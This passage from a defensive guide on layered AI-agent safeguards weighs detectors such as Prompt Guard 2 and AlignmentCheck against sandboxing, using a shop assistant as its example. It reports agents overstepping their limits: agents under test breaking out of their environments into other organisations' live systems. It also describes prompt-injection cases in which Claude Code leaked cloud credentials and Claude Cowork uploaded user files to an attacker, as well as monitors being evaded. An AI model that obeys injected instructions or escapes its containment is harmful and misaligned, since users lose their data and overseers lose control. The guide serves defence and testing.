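Prompt Guard 2 scans users' messages and tool results for explicit jailbreak wording. The first version also tried to detect subtler attempts to redirect an agent, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. Meta therefore left subtler attacks to the second scanner, AlignmentCheck, which uses a large language model to check after each step whether the agent's latest action fits the user's request. The model receives the agent's reasoning and actions but not the tool results, so an attacker has less opportunity to give it instructions directly.

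The third scanner, CodeShield, looks for insecure patterns in code that a model has written.

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the first two scanners on saved AgentDojo runs from ten models. In the attacked runs, a tool's result contained a planted instruction. They counted an attack as stopped if a scanner flagged the run at any point, and a harmless task as failed if a scanner flagged it.

| Scanners | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks completed |
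|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 let through 42.7% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and AlignmentCheck let through 16.4%. If their misses were independent, the two together would let through 7.0% of those attacks, for an overall attack success rate of about 1.23%. The measured rate with both scanners was 1.75%, about 40% higher than that but still well below the 2.9% for AlignmentCheck alone. The scanners' misses therefore overlap only moderately, probably because they scan different text for different things.

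With both scanners, the agents failed about one in ten of the harmless tasks they would otherwise have completed, nearly all because of AlignmentCheck. That loss may be worthwhile for an agent under frequent attack. But if only one task in 10,000 contained an attack, adding AlignmentCheck to Prompt Guard 2 at these rates would stop agents from completing about 7,500 tasks for each successful attack it prevented.

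The test used only one type of attack, and nobody adapted it to the scanners. Saved runs also can't show what an agent would have done after a block. In Ray's experiment, a block sometimes led to another successful attack.

CodeShield addresses a different problem, insecure code, so it plays no part in these results. In one of Meta's examples, a developer asks a coding agent for a way to filter users by e-mail domain, and the agent copies a popular but insecure SQL example from the web. The example contains no prompt injection for Prompt Guard 2 to detect, but CodeShield rejects the code until the agent uses a parameterised query. In tests on hand-labelled code, CodeShield caught 79% of the insecure examples, and 96% of its flags were correct.

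Meta also publishes a table that matches the scanners to five risks. It gives no detection rates and has no row for harmful content or false statements. If the shop installed all three scanners, two could catch an injected instruction, but none would check the 60-day refund claim.

### Why separate controls fail together

Engineers tried to make software failures independent long before language models existed. One approach was to have several teams each write their own version of a program, run all the versions and take the majority result. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs.

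*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random tests. Each version was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But more than one version failed on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 127 expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent.

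More than one programmer made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers forgot the second case. Students at both universities wrote versions that failed together, so the cause wasn't simply a shared teacher. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

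Knight and Leveson tested only one problem and did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately.

Filters can share difficult cases too, such as an injection that reads like ordinary office e-mail. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two filters that read the same input. With miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their misses, the share that gets past both is

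$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

If each filter misses 10% of attacks, the pair misses 1% when $\rho$ is 0, 3.7% when it is 0.3 and 10% when it is 1. In the last case the second filter adds nothing, even though it catches 90% of attacks on its own.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested seven safeguards around two older open models, using attacks adapted to each safeguard. They could not show that any pair had usefully different weaknesses. When they gave the safeguards the same attack prompts, four of the seven hardly ever changed the model's response.

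*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured overlap among controls that check an agent's actions before they run. The controls were several language models acting as judges and 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The table shows the share of 560 dangerous actions that each of two pairs of these controls missed.

| Pair | Misses alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
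|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers, $n$. For the two judges, $0.105^n=0.052$, so $n$ is about 1.3. The second judge therefore adds roughly a third of a layer, while the rules add nearly a whole one.

Choosing a judge from another company hardly helped. By a stricter count of misses, pairs of judges from the same company were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and pairs that included a DeepSeek judge were worth 1.26 to 1.34.

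Fixed rules have their own large gaps. They missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud services, which they didn't cover. On risky commands collected by another team, every control missed most cases, and the rules' misses overlapped more with the judges'. An attacker who knows the rules can also write an action that matches none of them, though Yang didn't test this. The main test detected no correlation between rules and judges, but Yang doesn't claim that this proves them independent.

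A filter's accuracy alone doesn't show how much it will add to existing filters. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, caught two or three that each group of three judges had missed. Before buying another filter, the shop should test it on attacks that get past its existing ones.

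*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. On one set of questions, a vision model and a related language model gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also shared more errors, so replacing two judges with more accurate models may make their errors less independent.

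Large panels have the same problem. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check labels for online shopping, estimates that they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven families did not perform meaningfully better than its best member. Neither study concerns attacks, but both suggest that a company should not assume judges are independent just because they have different names.

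*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model that tends to miss a weakness while writing code will also tend to miss it when checking the code. A second look by the same model can still help, as it did in the tests by Mariaccia and colleagues.

The shop can only learn how well its controls work together by testing them together. If it ran 300 attacks against the complete system and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that at most one attack in a million succeeds would take about three million attacks with none succeeding. Butler and Finelli make a related argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments on safety-critical software can't justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low.

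### What extra filters cost in false alarms

If five filters each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, together they stop $1-0.99^5$, or 4.9%, of harmless requests. The calculation is the same as for the shop's three filters. An agent that takes 20 steps, with one such filter on each step, fails to finish 18.2% of harmless tasks. With all five filters on every step, it fails to finish 63%.

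The total rate of wrong refusals is lower than calculated if the filters make the same mistakes, but it can also be higher. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate tests that their seven safeguards would together wrongly refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the assembled system refused 83%.

The way the shop combines its filters also affects how many of its alarms are for real attacks. Suppose it receives a million requests, 100 of which are attacks. Each filter catches 90% of attacks, wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and errs independently of the others.

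| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Five filters, any of which can block | 100 | About 49,000 | 0.2% |
| Two filters, which must agree to block | 81 | 100 | 45% |

The five filters catch ten more attacks than one filter does, but they also stop about 39,000 more harmless requests. An employee who reviewed the alarms would find one real attack in about 490 alarms.

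Requiring two filters to agree removes most false alarms but lets more attacks through. It works best when the filters raise false alarms on different harmless cases, which they sometimes do. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched computer records for signs of intrusion. With one way of presenting the records, only 19 distinct false alarms came from four or more models, while across all the tasks 350 came from one or two.

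A company can also save computation by running the second check only on cases that the first one flags. CodeShield works this way. Its first stage takes about 60 milliseconds and settles roughly 90% of cases, and a slower analysis handles the rest. The second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses, because missed cases never reach it.

### Should fixed limits come before detectors?

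Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) argues that developers should first restrict what an agent can reach, and then use detectors and training to influence what it does within those limits. The main reason it gives is that detectors always miss something. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which a classifier decides which commands may run without the user's approval. The classifier blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

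Human approval was an unreliable substitute, because users soon tired of the requests and approved about 93% of them. Anthropic then put the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that let it change files in its own workspace but blocked network access by default. Users no longer had to approve every harmless step, so approval requests fell by 84%.

In an internal test in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A detector that compares an agent's actions with the user's request had nothing to flag, because the user had supplied the instruction. Blocking the outside address, or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, would have prevented the leak no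 matter who wrote the instruction.

Security specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, consider it most important to refuse every tool call that a policy does not explicitly allow, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) also recommends enforcing limits outside the model. It tested three command-line agents and found a monitor that based its verdict on text the agent controlled.

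Fixed limits failed at Anthropic too. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which it needs to run. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The software allowed the upload because the address was on the approved list. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the credentials of the user's own session.

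The failure was in a component Anthropic had built itself, while the standard isolation software worked. But the isolation also stopped customers' security software from monitoring the agent.

Chennabasappa and colleagues argue that AlignmentCheck, a detector, adapts to new uses more easily than CaMeL, which needs policies written in advance. That flexibility is useful when nobody can list every proper action beforehand. Anthropic also checks tool results before the model reads them, because if a result later causes a leak, the log may record only a successful, authorised request.

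Anthropic's order, with limits before detectors, seems right for actions such as sending data, paying refunds or deleting files, where one miss can cause permanent damage and developers can state many of the limits in advance. It helps much less with answers because, as with CaMeL, bad content can still reach a permitted recipient.

Limits on access can also reduce the damage from failures that nobody anticipated. Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 fit none of the four threats. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* describes how agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic crossed the boundaries of their test environments and broke into other organisations' live systems.

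### A coverage matrix for the shop's assistant

The shop can combine limits and detectors in a coverage matrix. The matrix below lists a preventive control, a detector and a response for each threat. Exfiltration has two rows because an attack and an honest mistake need different detectors. False statements also have two rows, because relying on a wrong source needs different treatment from misreading a correct one.

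| Threat | Prevention | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | A model trained to refuse such requests | Content filter on messages, answers and outgoing e-mails; **empty for photos** | Refuse, and suspend accounts that keep trying |
| Prompt injection | Use the shop's own copy of warranty terms instead of opening web pages | Injection filter on all retrieved text; judge that compares tool calls with the customer's request | Remove the text, answer without it and alert the security team |
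| Exfiltration by an attacker | Search only the logged-in customer's records; e-mail tool that accepts an order number but no address | Alert when the software refuses a tool call | Suspend the session and revoke the assistant's access to e-mail |
| Exfiltration by mistake | The same e-mail tool | Ordinary code that compares the order's owner with the recipient | Hold the e-mail; if it has gone, tell the affected customer |
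| False statement, correct source | Insert the refund period from the current policy | Groundedness check on answers and e-mails | Retry with the relevant passage, then pass the question to staff |
| False statement, wrong source | Let only named employees edit policies, and give each page an expiry date | **Empty** | Correct the page and write to customers who received the wrong answer |

The matrix is only a plan until the shop has tested every cell.

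| Threat | Test of prevention | Test of detection | Test of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Send harmful requests with the filters off and count the answers | Send harmful requests and harmless ones in similar wording | Check that blocked text reaches neither the screen nor the outbox |
| Prompt injection | Ask about warranties and check that the assistant opens no outside page | Hide instructions in documents of realistic length, and include harmless manuals | Check that the text is gone and the customer still gets an answer |
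| Exfiltration by an attacker | Have the assistant request another customer's order and an outside address | Cause a refused call and time the alert | Revoke access during a task and check that no more e-mails leave |
| Exfiltration by mistake | Use two test customers with almost the same name | Swap the recipients deliberately, and include correct e-mails | Practise finding and contacting the affected customer |
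| False statement, correct source | Change the policy to 45 days and ask for the refund period | Mix true and false answers with the same wording | Count the false answers that remain after retries |
| False statement, wrong source | Try to edit a policy from an ordinary staff account | None yet | Put a wrong page in a test copy and time the search for affected customers |

The shop should record each test's result, date and software versions. A detector's entry might read "141 of 150 attacks caught, 3 of 300 harmless pages flagged". The shop should also try each detector on the other rows, because one that happens to catch some injections may be useful there, and one that flags every manual will cause trouble.

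Each empty cell needs an owner. A text-only filter can't check the photos of broken kettles that customers may send, so the chat service manager has to either buy a filter that reads images or switch off uploads. To catch wrong sources, the returns manager could compare the published policies with the current rules every month. Naming an owner means somebody has decided whether to accept the gap, though it doesn't lower the miss rate.

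The matrix also shows where two protections depend on one component. The same e-mail tool prevents both kinds of exfiltration, so a fault in it would weaken both protections. The content filter and the groundedness check might share a language model, and replacing that model would change both.

### Retesting and failures

A model can change without the customer's knowledge. Yang asked for one version of a judge and received a different one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, only the model name recorded with each response revealed the change. The shop should save that name with every check and run a small set of tests regularly, even if it has changed nothing itself.

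A new version of the judge model may make different kinds of errors. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and wrongly flagged 4. A shop that measured the change by customer complaints would think the filter had improved. The two runs also delivered the cases to the judge differently, which may have affected the results as much as the version did. In an earlier run that Yang's records attribute to Sonnet 4.6, the judge wrongly flagged only 6 harmless actions.

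The shop should rerun the affected tests whenever it changes a model, filter, threshold, prompt, tool or source of documents. If it lets the assistant send text messages, for example, none of its e-mail controls will cover them. It should also add new attacks to the tests from time to time, because a filter's results can depend on the attack method. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a guard classifier let 3% of attacks succeed with one method and 19% with another.

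Filters can also stop working altogether. Suppose a filter misses 5% of attacks while running and is unavailable 1% of the time. If the software lets everything through during an outage, the overall miss rate rises only to about 6%. But an attacker who can cause the outage, as with the judge that never returned a verdict in Fomin's test, can get every attack through.

Blocking everything during an outage is safer but disrupts the service. If the shop had five such filters and their outages were independent, it would block all requests 4.9% of the time. The shop can instead choose a different rule for each action. When a filter is down, the assistant could show the customer the published refund policy, put outgoing e-mails in a queue and pass refund payments to staff.

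A review queue needs people to read it. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. The judge's miss rate is 1.4% if a reviewer stops all of those actions, but 9.8% if nobody is available and the actions run anyway. The shop can avoid the higher rate by making unreviewed actions expire instead of run.

Some failures need a faster response than a person can give. The guidance from AWS and SANS recommends suspending an agent automatically when it crosses a set limit. The company should then revoke the agent's credentials, block its outgoing traffic, disable its tools and restrict its access to data. It should also keep records that the agent can't alter, so investigators can reconstruct what happened. The company also has to test the shutdown, because *Ring-0 by Default* found a case in which the software reported that it had stopped a process that was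 still running.
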